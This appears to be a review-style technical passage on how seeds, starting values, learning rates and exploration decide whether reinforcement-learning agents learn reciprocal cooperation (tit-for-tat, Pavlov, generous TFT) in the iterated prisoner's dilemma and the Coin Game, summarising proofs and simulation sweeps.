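# How random seeds and hyperparameters affect whether learning agents come to reciprocate in social dilemmas

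## The games, the learners and what varies between runs

In a social dilemma, each participant does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if everyone cooperated. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a single round, neither player has a reason to cooperate. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the same two players meet repeatedly and can respond to earlier moves, answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) describes this kind of exchange, called direct reciprocity, as one of the best-known mechanisms by which cooperation evolves.

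Computer scientists have put learning agents into the same game since the 1990s. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Even when the algorithm and game are the same, some pairs of agents learn to reciprocate cooperation while others end up defecting forever. The difference can come from the random numbers drawn at the start, or from a setting that the researcher picked without much thought. A single successful run therefore shows little more than that reciprocity is possible. Researchers also need to know in what share of runs it appears when the same algorithm is trained many times, and over what range of settings.

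A single setting can determine whether learning agents come to reciprocate. The simulations in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) started from populations of learners that had settled on a forgiving form of reciprocity, then moved a random fraction of the agents away from it. The whole population returned to reciprocity in all 500 simulations when learning rates differed between agents, but no agent returned in any of the 500 when all agents shared one learning rate.

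### The game and its strategies

Most work on opponent shaping, a family of learning methods described below, uses the payoffs in Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1 (the reward, R), and mutual defection gives each −2 (the punishment, P). If only one player defects, the defector gets 0 (the temptation, T) and the cooperator gets −3 (the sucker's payoff, S).

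A memory-one policy depends only on the previous round. Five probabilities define it: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible pairs of moves. The table lists these probabilities for the strategies that recur in this literature. In each pair, the player's own move comes first, so CD means "I cooperated, the other defected". The last two columns give the long-run average payoff per round.

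| Strategy | Start | CC | CD | DC | DD | Against itself | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Generous TFT, forgiving one defection in ten | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | −1 | −2.1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2.5 |

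Reciprocity means cooperating more after the other player cooperates than after it defects. TFT is the clearest example. Pavlov fits the definition only in part. After cooperating, it responds to a defection by defecting, but after defecting, it keeps defecting if the other player cooperated and switches to cooperation if the other player defected. It therefore does worse than TFT against a partner that always defects, because it cooperates every second round and gets the sucker's payoff each time.

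### Why repetition allows many equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. When the game is repeated, a move now affects how the other player behaves later, so different threats and promises can sustain very different patterns of play as equilibria.

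By the folk theorem, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) states it in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, any achievable pair of average payoffs is the outcome of some equilibrium if the players care enough about the future and each gets more than it could secure against a hostile partner. With the payoffs above, a player can secure −2. So −1 each is an equilibrium outcome for patient players, and so is −0.6 for one and −1.9 for the other. Garrido-Merchán concludes that readers learn almost nothing from a report that agents "reached an equilibrium" of the IPD.

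How patient must the players be? The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on a reward one round later. Suppose both play grim trigger. Cooperating forever is worth $R/(1-\gamma)$. Defecting earns T once and then P in every later round, because the other player never forgives. Cooperation holds if

$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; T + \frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{0-(-1)}{0-(-2)} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

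At the discount factor of 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues use, cooperation is worth −25 and defection −48, so the condition holds by a wide margin. At 0.4, cooperation is worth about −1.67 and defection about −1.33, so defection is worth more.

The threshold depends on the strategy. TFT punishes for only one round, so it must also deter a partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating. This requires $\gamma \ge (T-R)/(R-S)$, which is again 1/2 here. With Garrido-Merchán's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the TFT threshold rises to 2/3 while the grim trigger threshold stays at 1/2. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the condition $\gamma > (T-R)/(R-P)$ for Pavlov. With the opponent-shaping payoffs that ratio is 1, so no discount factor meets the condition. Their results on Pavlov concern payoffs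 that reward cooperation more strongly, so they do not carry over to the game in the table.

If one of two TFT players defects by mistake, they then take turns defecting on each other. The player due to retaliate would earn more by letting the mistake pass whenever $\gamma$ is above 1/2. A high $\gamma$ therefore makes the threat of retaliation effective but also makes retaliating worse than forgiving. This helps to explain why Bertrand and colleagues find that only always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov, and not TFT, are stable symmetric policies for the memory-one agents they study.

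We can't tell from any of this where learners will end up. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained memory-one agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each round had a 95% chance of being followed by another. They even started each game as if both players had just cooperated. The agents could have played TFT, grim trigger or Pavlov, but they cooperated robustly only after the experimenters changed the payoffs so much that cooperating gave the highest payoff in a single round, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma.

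### How the agents learn

Q-learning keeps a table with one number for each combination of situation and action, an estimate of the discounted reward that will follow. In the memory-one IPD there are four situations and two actions, so eight numbers describe an agent (the opening situation is fixed by hand or drawn at random). After each round the agent corrects one of them:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

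Here $s$ is the previous pair of moves, $a$ the agent's action, $r$ the reward it received and $s'$ the new pair of moves. The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and a new one, which is the latest reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of this gap each update closes. Under the usual $\varepsilon$-greedy scheme, the agent mostly takes the action with the higher estimate but takes another with a small probability $\varepsilon$, called the exploration rate.

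The arbitrary starting values in the table can change the course of a run. If two agents always defect at $\gamma = 0.96$, their estimate for defecting approaches −2/(1 − 0.96) = −50, where the update becomes zero and learning stops. But if the entry for cooperating after mutual defection started at −45, the agents will switch to cooperating once the estimate for defecting drops below −45.

An independent learner applies such a rule to its own reward and treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is correct as long as the other agent stays still and wrong as soon as it learns too. (The theory in Bertrand and colleagues covers a special case, self-play, in which one table chooses the moves of both players.)

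Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without a table of values. The numbers $\theta$ encode the policy, and $V$ is its expected discounted reward. The agent moves $\theta$ a small step in the direction that raises $V$ fastest, and the learning rate sets the step size. For two memory-one policies, a formula gives $V$ exactly. In larger games, the agent has to estimate the direction from sampled play, which adds noise.

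An agent that uses opponent shaping also accounts for how its own policy affects what the other agent learns. For example, if it punishes defection, cooperation becomes more rewarding than defection for its partner. The partner's next update then moves toward cooperation, which benefits the first agent. LOLA, the method of Foerster and colleagues, includes this effect in the gradient. It requires an assumed learning rate for the other agent, called the look-ahead rate.

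### The Coin Game

In the IPD, each move is labelled as either cooperation or defection. In most real conflicts, cooperation is a pattern of behaviour that an agent has to discover. Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced a small game with this property, originally named Coins. Two players, one red and one blue, move around a grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

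Players cooperate in this game by taking only coins of their own colour. If two equally quick players take every coin they can, each collects half of the coins, and half of those belong to the other player. Each player's gains and losses then cancel, so the expected score is zero. A policy for this game must depend on both the board and the partner's past behaviour, so researchers represent it with a neural network.

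Scores from different versions of the game are not comparable. The original board is 5×5, and a game lasts 500 steps on average. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) uses a 3×3 board that always holds exactly one coin, which caps the cooperative reward at 1/3 per step. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) puts two coins on the board at once and reduces the penalty from 2 points to 1, which makes theft less harmful.

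### Runs, seeds and hyperparameters

A run is one complete training of a group of agents from a fresh start. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an algorithm with all its settings specified to a subspecies of laboratory rat, and the agent from each run to an individual animal. Agents from different runs can differ in their initial weights or values and in the experience they happen to collect, so one run is not enough to describe how the algorithm behaves.

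The random seed is the number that fixes these chance events, which differ between experiments. When agents learn the memory-one IPD from exact gradients, the seed sets only the initial policies. The rest of the run is deterministic, so if two runs with the same settings end differently, they must have started in different basins of attraction, the regions of starting points that lead to each outcome. In Q-learning, the seed also fixes the exploratory moves. In the Coin Game, it fixes the network's initial weights, the sampled actions and the places where coins appear. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate seeds for the agent and the environment. If they share one seed, an algorithm with a larger network draws more random numbers during initialization, so the environment's random events then differ between the algorithms being compared.

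Two runs with the same seed can still differ. In *Habitats* (2026), a language model writes reward functions for Q-learning agents. The seed controls the environment's starting state and the agents' exploration, but the calls to the outside language model are unseeded. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), which trains language-model agents, seeds the usual software libraries, but computations spread over many processors still may not repeat exactly. It also counts training that resumes after an interruption as one run.

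A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before training, such as a learning rate. Researchers disagree about whether the random seed is one. In language processing, *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) treats it as one and approves of keeping the seed that scores best on validation data. Patterson and colleagues insist that the seed is not a tuneable hyperparameter. Picking the best of several runs is fine for someone who needs a single working model, but anyone measuring how often reciprocity appears has to count all the runs.

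The algorithm's settings (learning rate, look-ahead rate, batch size and network design) should also be distinguished from the game's (payoffs, board size and the chance that play continues). Changing the payoffs changes which outcomes are equilibria, while changing the learning rate only changes which of those equilibria the agents reach.

The discount factor can be part of the game or a hyperparameter of the learner. Zhao and colleagues treat it as part of the game, representing the chance that play continues. Patterson and colleagues note that many algorithms discount rewards in tasks that have no discounting, in which case it is a hyperparameter and the experimenter should score performance without it. Lerer and Peysakhovich use both kinds in one experiment. Their Coins games continue with probability 0.998 per step, while the learning algorithm discounts at 0.98, so the game lasts about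 500 steps on average but the agents learn as if only the next 50 or so mattered. A study that finds defection at a discount factor of 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 may only have found the threshold above which grim trigger can sustain cooperation in that game.

Two algorithm settings, memory and exploration rate, affect which equilibria exist or remain stable. An agent without memory cannot reward cooperation in earlier rounds, which limits the equilibria available to it. Bertrand and colleagues show that Pavlov stops being stable if the exploration rate is too high.

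### Why high reward does not show reciprocity

Two agents that always cooperate earn −1 each per round, as do two TFT players, so joint reward cannot be used to distinguish unconditional cooperation from reciprocity. In a noisier game, unconditional cooperators can even score higher than reciprocators. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's Coins experiments, agents trained to maximise the sum of both scores earned 68 points each when paired together, while the researchers' reciprocating agents earned 63. Against a defector, however, the unconditional cooperators scored −56 and the defector 109, while the reciprocator scored −14 and the defector 32.

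So a claim of reciprocity needs both a test against a partner that always defects and evidence that the agents cooperate with each other. The second is needed because an agent that always defects would pass the first. Zhao and colleagues test agents against a constant defector in both the IPD and the Coin Game. They also count a memory-one IPD run as having "found TFT" if the average reward exceeds 80% of the social optimum and both agents cooperate with probability below 0.65 after a defection. They acknowledge that these cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, and 0.65 is lenient, since an agent that cooperates after 60% of defections would meet it. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) also requires both a high payoff and a policy that varies measurably with context. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of multi-agent tests, goes further by pairing Coins agents with unfamiliar cooperators, defectors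 and reciprocators. The harshest reciprocators retaliate for 100 steps after a single stolen coin.

An agent can appear to retaliate against defection without its response sustaining cooperation. Economists studying pricing algorithms face the same problem with sellers who keep prices high instead of undercutting each other. They call collusion genuine if rewards and punishments sustain it, and spurious if the algorithms merely fail to find profitable undercutting (*Learning to Charge More*, 2025). In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers and then froze their policies. Prices ended up about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs when the researchers forced one seller to undercut, but it also did so in 960 pairs when they forced a price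 increase, which is the cooperative move. The best possible deviation would have raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average, so the rival's response did not deter it. When sellers from different runs were paired, the premium over the competitive price shrank by 80%.

This is a strict test because the policies are frozen. In earlier experiments, re-matched sellers kept learning and recovered part of their coordination. The response to the price increase is hard to reconcile with reciprocity, because an agent that retaliates against generosity as readily as against defection is not reciprocating, even if the pair is doing well.

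## Proofs that starting values and learning rates select the outcome

Whether learners end up reciprocating or defecting depends on the basin of attraction in which a run starts and on whether its updates move it out of that basin. For most algorithms, only simulations can locate the edges of the basins, but proofs exist for a few simple learners. Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners with certain starting values move from always defecting to Pavlov. James Wolfe and Joshua Plotkin, in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, combine proofs with simulations to explain why a population of selfish gradient learners defects if everyone learns at the same rate but reciprocates if the rates vary.

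The starting values determine which basin of attraction a run begins in. The learning rate affects the outcome less directly. If the rate is small and all agents share it, it mostly affects how long learning takes. Gradient learners with half the rate follow nearly the same path in twice as many steps. The rate can change the outcome if the steps are large enough to cross into another basin, or if agents have different rates, because they then move unequal distances and follow a different path. With random exploration, the rate also determines how much one unlucky round changes the agents' estimates.

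### The fixed points of a shared table

The two players in Bertrand and colleagues' model share one Q-table, and each sees the previous round from its own perspective. After mutual cooperation or mutual defection, they look up the same entries and so make the same move, unless one explores.

A symmetric fixed point is a policy that always chooses the action with the highest Q-value, given the Q-values that result when the partner follows the same policy. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) identified three among the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies, and they are the stable policies named earlier: always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov. Grim trigger need not punish forever here, because it remembers only one round. Two players who use it return to cooperating as soon as both happen to cooperate while exploring.

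Pavlov qualifies only if a player can't come out ahead by defecting once. Suppose both players have been cooperating and one defects. The defector gains $T-R$ in that round. Because the players' moves differed, both defect in the next round, and the defector loses $R-P$ relative to mutual cooperation. Cooperation then resumes. The defector doesn't come out ahead if $\gamma(R-P) > T-R$, which is the condition given earlier.

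Bertrand and colleagues set their payoffs with one number $g$ between 1 and 2: $2g$ for mutual cooperation, $g$ for cooperating alone, $2+g$ for defecting alone and 2 for mutual defection. At $g=1.8$ these are 3.6, 1.8, 3.8 and 2. Defecting against Pavlov then gains 0.2 now and loses 1.6 a round later, so any discount factor above 0.125 makes it unprofitable. Their experiments with Q-tables use 0.6. With the standard payoffs, which in the same order are −1, −3, 0 and −2, defecting gains 1 and loses 1 a round later. No discount factor below 1 makes that unprofitable, so the theorems on Pavlov do not cover that game.

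### From always defect to Pavlov

The agents start with estimated values that favor defecting in every situation, and play begins as if both had just defected. $Q(DD,C)$ is the estimated value of cooperating after mutual defection, and the other values are written the same way. The table below gives Bertrand and colleagues' three conditions on the starting values.

| Condition | At $g=1.8$, $\gamma=0.6$ | What it makes possible |
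|---|---|---|
| $Q(DD,C) > \frac{P}{1-\gamma}$ | $Q(DD,C)$ above 5 | Leaving always defect |
| $Q(DD,C) < \frac{R}{1-\gamma}-\frac{R-P}{1-\gamma^2} < Q(CC,C)$, and $Q(DD,D) < Q(CC,C)$ | $Q(DD,C)$ below 6.5, $Q(CC,C)$ above 6.5 | Moving on to Pavlov |
| $Q(CC,C) < \frac{R}{1-\gamma}$ | $Q(CC,C)$ below 9 | Staying there |

The value of cooperating after mutual defection must start between 5 and 6.5, and the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation must start between 6.5 and 9.

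In one example, the learning rate is 0.1, the agents do not explore, and the starting values meet the conditions. After mutual defection, the table has 7 for defecting and 6 for cooperating. After mutual cooperation, it has 8.5 for defecting and 8 for cooperating.

At first both agents defect and earn 2 a round. The estimate for defecting falls from 7 towards 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5, and after 17 rounds it drops below 6, the estimate for cooperating. Because the agents share a table, they both switch in the same round, so each earns 3.6 the first time it cooperates.

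After mutual cooperation, however, defecting still has the higher estimate in the table, so the agents alternate between defecting and cooperating. This policy, which cooperates after mutual defection and defects after anything else, is called lose-shift. While they alternate, the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 6.5, the value of alternating forever from that point. Two such defections bring it from 8.5 to 7.99, just under the estimate of 8 for cooperating. From round 22 onwards the agents cooperate every time, and their policy is now Pavlov. The estimate for cooperating then rises towards 9 while the estimate for defecting no longer changes, so they never switch back.

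Bertrand and colleagues prove that, without exploration, any starting values that meet the conditions lead to Pavlov. The learning rate affects only how long this takes, and the time grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$. At a rate of 0.01, the first phase of the example takes 173 rounds instead of 17.

A small change to a single starting value can change the outcome, even when the payoffs, algorithm and learning rate stay the same. If the starting value of cooperating after mutual defection is lowered from 6 to 4.9, the agents defect forever, because the estimate for defecting never falls below 5. If that value stays at 6 but the starting value of cooperating after mutual cooperation is lowered from 8 to 6.4, the agents alternate forever and average 2.8 a round.

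To escape always defect, the agents must start by overestimating the value of cooperating. Cooperating once against a partner that keeps defecting is worth 4.8 in this game (1.8 immediately, plus the discounted value of 2 a round afterwards), but the conditions require a starting estimate above 5. The agents escape because they act on this overestimate together before anything corrects it.

To choose such values without knowing the answer in advance, Bertrand and colleagues suggest training first with completely random play. In the example, this gives 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every situation. The second number breaks their requirement that the value of cooperating after mutual defection start below 6.5. Working through the updates with a learning rate of 0.1 and no exploration shows that the agents still reach Pavlov, and both cooperate from the tenth round on. So the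 conditions are sufficient but not necessary, although the paper illustrates them with runs that break one condition and miss Pavlov. A similar warm-up also worked with neural networks. In five runs with a discount factor of 0.8, networks trained first against a random player and then against themselves reached Pavlov after roughly 6,000 iterations.

### What exploration does to the proof

Exploration breaks the synchrony. An agent that tries cooperating alone earns 1.8, and the update pulls its optimistic estimate down. Repeated often enough, this takes the estimate below 5 and closes the way out. The second theorem of Bertrand and colleagues limits how much of this the agents can withstand. If Pavlov is still a fixed point at exploration rate $\varepsilon$ and the learning rate satisfies

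$$\alpha \le \frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\log(1/\delta)},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the agents reach Pavlov or lose-shift, in a number of iterations proportional to $1/\alpha$. A low learning rate helps because each misleading round then moves the estimates only a little. The rarer the exploration, the higher the learning rate can be, and a stronger guarantee requires a lower one. The theorem describes $C$ as independent of the rewards, the discount factor and the starting values, but the number of exploratory moves that the proof can absorb depends on all three. Nobody should read off a safe learning rate from this formula.

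The guarantee that agents learn "Pavlov or lose-shift" is also weaker than it sounds. Bertrand and colleagues call both policies cooperative, but two lose-shift players spend half their time in mutual defection. A lose-shift player cooperates only after its partner has defected, which is the reverse of reciprocity. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that exploring agents stay at Pavlov once they reach it.

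The accompanying sweep ran each combination of learning rate and exploration rate 100 times, for 2,000 iterations, from optimistic starting values. Cooperation was more frequent at low values of both rates, and no run achieved it at an exploration rate of 0.2.

Noise is a more likely cause of that failure than the one Bertrand and colleagues give, which is that Pavlov is no longer a stable point. By their own formula for the Q-values, Pavlov remains a fixed point with these payoffs up to an exploration rate of about 0.255. But exploration shrinks the advantage of cooperating over defecting after mutual cooperation, from 0.76 if nobody explores to 0.12 at an exploration rate of 0.2. At a learning rate of 0.1, one unexpected defection lowers the estimate for cooperating by about 0.19, enough to reverse the ranking. Such surprises are frequent, since at least one of the two agents departs from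 its policy in 36% of rounds. The proof would not have guaranteed success here anyway, because its bound on the number of exploratory moves becomes uninformative above an exploration rate of about 1/8 when the learning rate is small.

Exploration matters for the standard payoffs too. The three phases of the path require only that mutual cooperation have a higher payoff than mutual defection, so two agents that share a table and never explore could follow it in the standard game. They would keep playing Pavlov only because neither tries defecting. At a discount factor of 0.96, a defection gains 1 and loses 0.96, so agents that explored could discover that defecting increases their return.

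Optimistic starting values can produce cooperation even between agents that cannot reciprocate because they don't remember past moves. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) describes such Q-learners in the donation game, where cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives the partner a larger benefit $b$. If exploration is below $1-\sqrt{c/b}$, sufficiently optimistic learners settle at a point where their estimates for cooperating and defecting are equal and they mostly cooperate. The paper attributes this state, which disappears above the threshold, to insufficient exploration.

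### When cooperating more pays a gradient learner

Wolfe and Plotkin study agents that have no Q-tables and instead follow the exact gradient of their own payoff. The agents use reactive strategies, which depend only on the partner's last move. They cooperate with probability $p$ if the partner cooperated and with probability $q$ if the partner defected. The difference $r = p-q$ is the degree of reciprocity, which is 1 for TFT and 0 for both always cooperate and always defect.

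The game is the donation game with $c/b = 1/2$. With $b=2$ and $c=1$, subtracting 2 from every payoff gives the standard game's payoffs of −1, −2, 0 and −3. These results therefore apply to the usual payoffs, unlike the theorems on Pavlov, but the agents maximise the long-run average instead of a discounted sum.

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the shares of rounds in which agents 1 and 2 cooperate in the long run. Agent 2 cooperates with probability $q_2$ after a defection and with a probability higher by $r_2$ after a cooperation, so $x_2 = q_2 + r_2x_1$. Agent 1's average payoff is therefore

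$$\pi_1 = b\,x_2 - c\,x_1 = b\,q_2 + (b\,r_2 - c)\,x_1.$$

Agent 1 controls only $x_1$. Cooperating more raises its payoff if the partner's degree of reciprocity is above $c/b$ and lowers it if the partner's reciprocity is below $c/b$. Raising either $p_1$ or $q_1$ raises $x_1$, so both components of the gradient have the same sign, which depends only on the partner. Agent 1's own reciprocity affects how far it moves but not in which direction.

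If $p$ and $q$ are drawn uniformly at random, $p-q$ exceeds 1/2 with probability 1/8, because the points where it does so fill a triangle with two sides of length 1/2 in the unit square of possible strategies. Cooperating more is therefore worthwhile with one random partner in eight.

That describes only the first step, not the size of a basin, because the partner is also learning and its degree of reciprocity changes as it does. An agent that cuts back on cooperation lowers $p$ in proportion to how often its partner cooperates, and $q$ in proportion to how often its partner defects. If the partner mostly defects, the agent's forgiveness ($q$) falls faster than its tendency to return cooperation ($p$). Its degree of reciprocity therefore rises even as it cooperates less, and can cross the threshold from below.

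### Slow learners preserve reciprocity

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 such agents, which all played against the entire population and updated at the same time. The agents started from random strategies, with every probability kept between 0.001 and 0.999. When they all had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in always defect. When their rates were drawn uniformly from 0.01 to 0.39, which gives the same average, it ended near generous TFT. This version returns practically every cooperation and forgives just under half of all defections, far more than the generous TFT in the earlier table. Its degree of reciprocity is exactly $c/b$, so a partner earns the same whatever it does and has no gradient to learn from. Payoffs there are about 0.5 per round, compared with almost zero in the defecting population (with $b=1$ and $c=1/2$).

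Both populations begin by cooperating less. Against a random population, the gradient points towards lower $p$ and lower $q$ at every possible strategy, even TFT. Fast learners follow it quickly and stop both returning cooperation and forgiving defection. Slow learners have hardly changed by the time most of the others defect, and then the direction of the gradient changes. When the rest of the population always defects, there is almost no cooperation to respond to, so $q$ falls 999 times as fast as $p$. A slow learner that began with a high $p$ therefore stops forgiving defection but continues to return cooperation, which brings it close to TFT.

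Soon every agent has minimal forgiveness, and only the values of $p$ still differ. The population with varied learning rates then has more defectors and a lower average $p$ than the uniform one, but its most reciprocal members are more reciprocal than anyone in the uniform population. Those few agents matter because the gradient weights each pair's interaction by $1/(1-r_1r_2)^2$, which grows steeply when both sides reciprocate. In a population of defectors and agents with a degree of reciprocity of 0.9, the reciprocators gain by becoming still more reciprocal if they make up more than about 2.3% of the population. The defectors start to become more reciprocal only when the reciprocators exceed about 40%.

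An experiment that switched the learning rates partway through supports this account. Once forgiveness had collapsed in the population with varied rates, Wolfe and Plotkin gave everyone the same low rate from then on, and the population still reached generous TFT. They switched the uniform population to varied rates at the same point, and it still ended in always defect. The distribution of $p$ at the switch therefore determined the outcome, and the earlier learning rates mattered because they had shaped that distribution.

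The proofs cover only part of the simulated runs. Write $s$ for an agent's degree of reciprocity once forgiveness is at its minimum. If the population average of $(bs-c)(1+s)$ is positive and agents cannot regain forgiveness, everyone converges to TFT. If the average is negative even after each positive term receives the largest weight that any agent could give it, everyone converges to always defect. Neither condition held when the two simulated populations entered the unforgiving stage. The uniform population met the condition for always defect by step 1,900, so its convergence to always defect is proved from that point. The varied population regained forgiveness before it met the condition for TFT, so its rise to generous TFT is shown only by simulation.

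A separate theorem shows that uniform learners cannot repair cooperation after losing it. If all agents start with the same strategy and learning rate, their strategies stay identical. Once their common degree of reciprocity is below $c/b$, each agent gains by cooperating less, so $p$ and $q$ can only fall. The theorem requires steps small enough not to jump over the threshold, $\eta b \le (1-c/b)^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. That condition holds here (0.2 ≤ 0.25). In a simulation of 250 agents, Wolfe and Plotkin raised every agent's forgiveness one millionth above generous TFT. The population fell into defection when all agents had the same learning rate but recovered when the rates varied.

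In groups of 10, outcomes were mixed over much of the range of benefits and costs that the researchers tried. In groups of 1,000, nearly every run with given settings ended the same way, because random differences between starting populations averaged out. A larger benefit relative to the cost and a wider spread of learning rates each made cooperation more frequent. Even a population with uniform learning rates came close to generous TFT if the researchers added random noise to each update.

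Noise did not help isolated pairs of agents cooperate. Wolfe and Plotkin ran 1,000 such pairs with a learning rate of 0.02 and a little noise. By step 1,240, 98.9% of the pairs cooperated in fewer than 5% of rounds, and the remaining 1.1% cooperated almost always. Starting points can evidently still decide a pair's outcome, but they rarely lead to cooperation. Both members of each pair learned at the same rate, so the experiment does not show whether a slow learner could lead a fast one to cooperate. The agents also knew their gradients exactly, apart from the added noise.

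### Two learners with separate tables

Most IPD experiments train two agents with separate value tables, but Bertrand and colleagues call a shared table crucial to their proofs. The worked example shows why. If two separate tables start with identical values and nobody explores, the agents take the same path as before. If the starting values differ, one agent will usually try cooperating while its partner still defects, and earn 1.8. Unless the partner switches at nearly the same time, each further attempt pulls the agent's estimate for cooperating towards 4.8 as its other values settle. The shared table removes this coordination problem, which is a large part of why reciprocity is hard to learn.

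When agents have separate tables and never stop exploring, their starting values need not determine the eventual outcome. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, prove that for sufficiently small learning rates two such agents keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each is a best response to some strategy. This is because the agents' exploratory moves can always, by chance, resemble those of a different partner, and the agents can then learn the best response to that partner and abandon their current strategies. A run therefore has no final outcome, and results can only be reported as the share of time spent in each pair. The proof gives no useful limit on how long the agents take to reach a given pair. With some combinations of low learning and exploration rates, starting values still influenced the results after 200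 million rounds.

Meylahn and Schäfer also propose a rule of thumb for which strategy will last longer. In each equilibrium they look for the situation where the better action leads the worse one by the smallest margin, since noise can most easily reverse the ranking there. Pavlov should outlast always defect if its smallest margin is the larger of the two. As exploration approaches zero, this requires

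$$\gamma > \frac{(T-R)+(P-S)}{R-P}.$$

For the payoffs in Bertrand and colleagues' example, the threshold is 0.25, twice the minimum discount factor for Pavlov to be an equilibrium, and their discount factor of 0.6 is well above it. For the standard payoffs, the threshold is 2, which is higher than any possible discount factor. This argument is a heuristic, not a theorem, but it suggests that the difference in payoffs would lead to different outcomes in the two games even without a shared table.

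*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about basins of attraction for two separate learners with a simplified memory. The agents hold their policies fixed for a long batch of rounds, estimate what each action is worth against the partner's current policy, and then move their working values a fraction of the way towards those estimates. That fraction is the policy learning rate. The agents remember only whether both players cooperated in the last round. This rules out Pavlov and TFT and leaves grim trigger and always defect as possible equilibria.

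The policy learning rate does not change which equilibria exist, but it does change how many starting points lead to each. At a rate of 1, an agent switches immediately to its best response, however slight the advantage. At a low rate, its values change gradually, and it switches sooner when the advantage is larger. If its values favour defecting by $a$ and its new estimates favour cooperating by $\Delta$, the switch takes a time proportional to $\ln(1+a/\Delta)$. When both agents are revising their policies, the one that switches first changes what the other should do. In the limit of very small steps and very long batches, Martucci and colleagues use these advantages to derive bounds on the basins of grim trigger and always defect, the sets of starting points that lead to each strategy. Reducing the rate enlarges the basin of grim trigger for some payoffs, discount factors and exploration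 rates, and the basin of always defect for others, so it does not reliably promote cooperation.

*Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) maps two learners' starting strategies to their final ones. For some payoffs, only full cooperation and full defection are stable, and the map is simple. For others, the map is more intricate, and pairs can also end with one player exploiting the other to varying degrees. Slight differences between starting strategies then change the final state, especially near the edge of the basin of mutual defection, so two random seeds that draw almost the same initial policies could produce opposite results.

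For richer strategies and longer memories, the available proofs only cover learners that start near an equilibrium. Martucci and colleagues cite a 2026 result that Q-learners and gradient learners converge to certain equilibria of repeated games if they start close enough. How close they have to start, and hence what share of random seeds would put them close enough, is still an open problem.

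## Simulation sweeps with independent Q-learners

For cases the proofs don't cover, researchers run parameter sweeps, training pairs of agents over a grid of settings and counting the outcomes. *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) is an early example. It varied how many past rounds the Q-learners could see, how long they explored, and whether they stored learned values in a table or a recurrent neural network. Every learner found the best way to play against a fixed tit-for-tat partner. Pairs of learners had more trouble, because each agent's partner kept changing its behavior and neither had a built-in inclination to cooperate. Agents did best when they saw more past rounds, used tables and explored for longer.

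Later sweeps measured the size of these effects, but more exploration helps agents cooperate in some sweeps and prevents cooperation in others. Comparing exploration rates across studies also requires care. In most of this section, a rate of 0.1 means the agent picks randomly between its two actions in one round in ten, so it departs from its preferred action in one round in twenty.

### Defection traps

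The simplest learners have no memory of earlier rounds and keep only two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) pairs such agents in a game with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 2.5 for defecting alone and −0.5 for cooperating alone, and a discount factor of 0.95. Compte scales the estimates to match payoffs per round, so an agent that always receives 1 has an estimate of 1.

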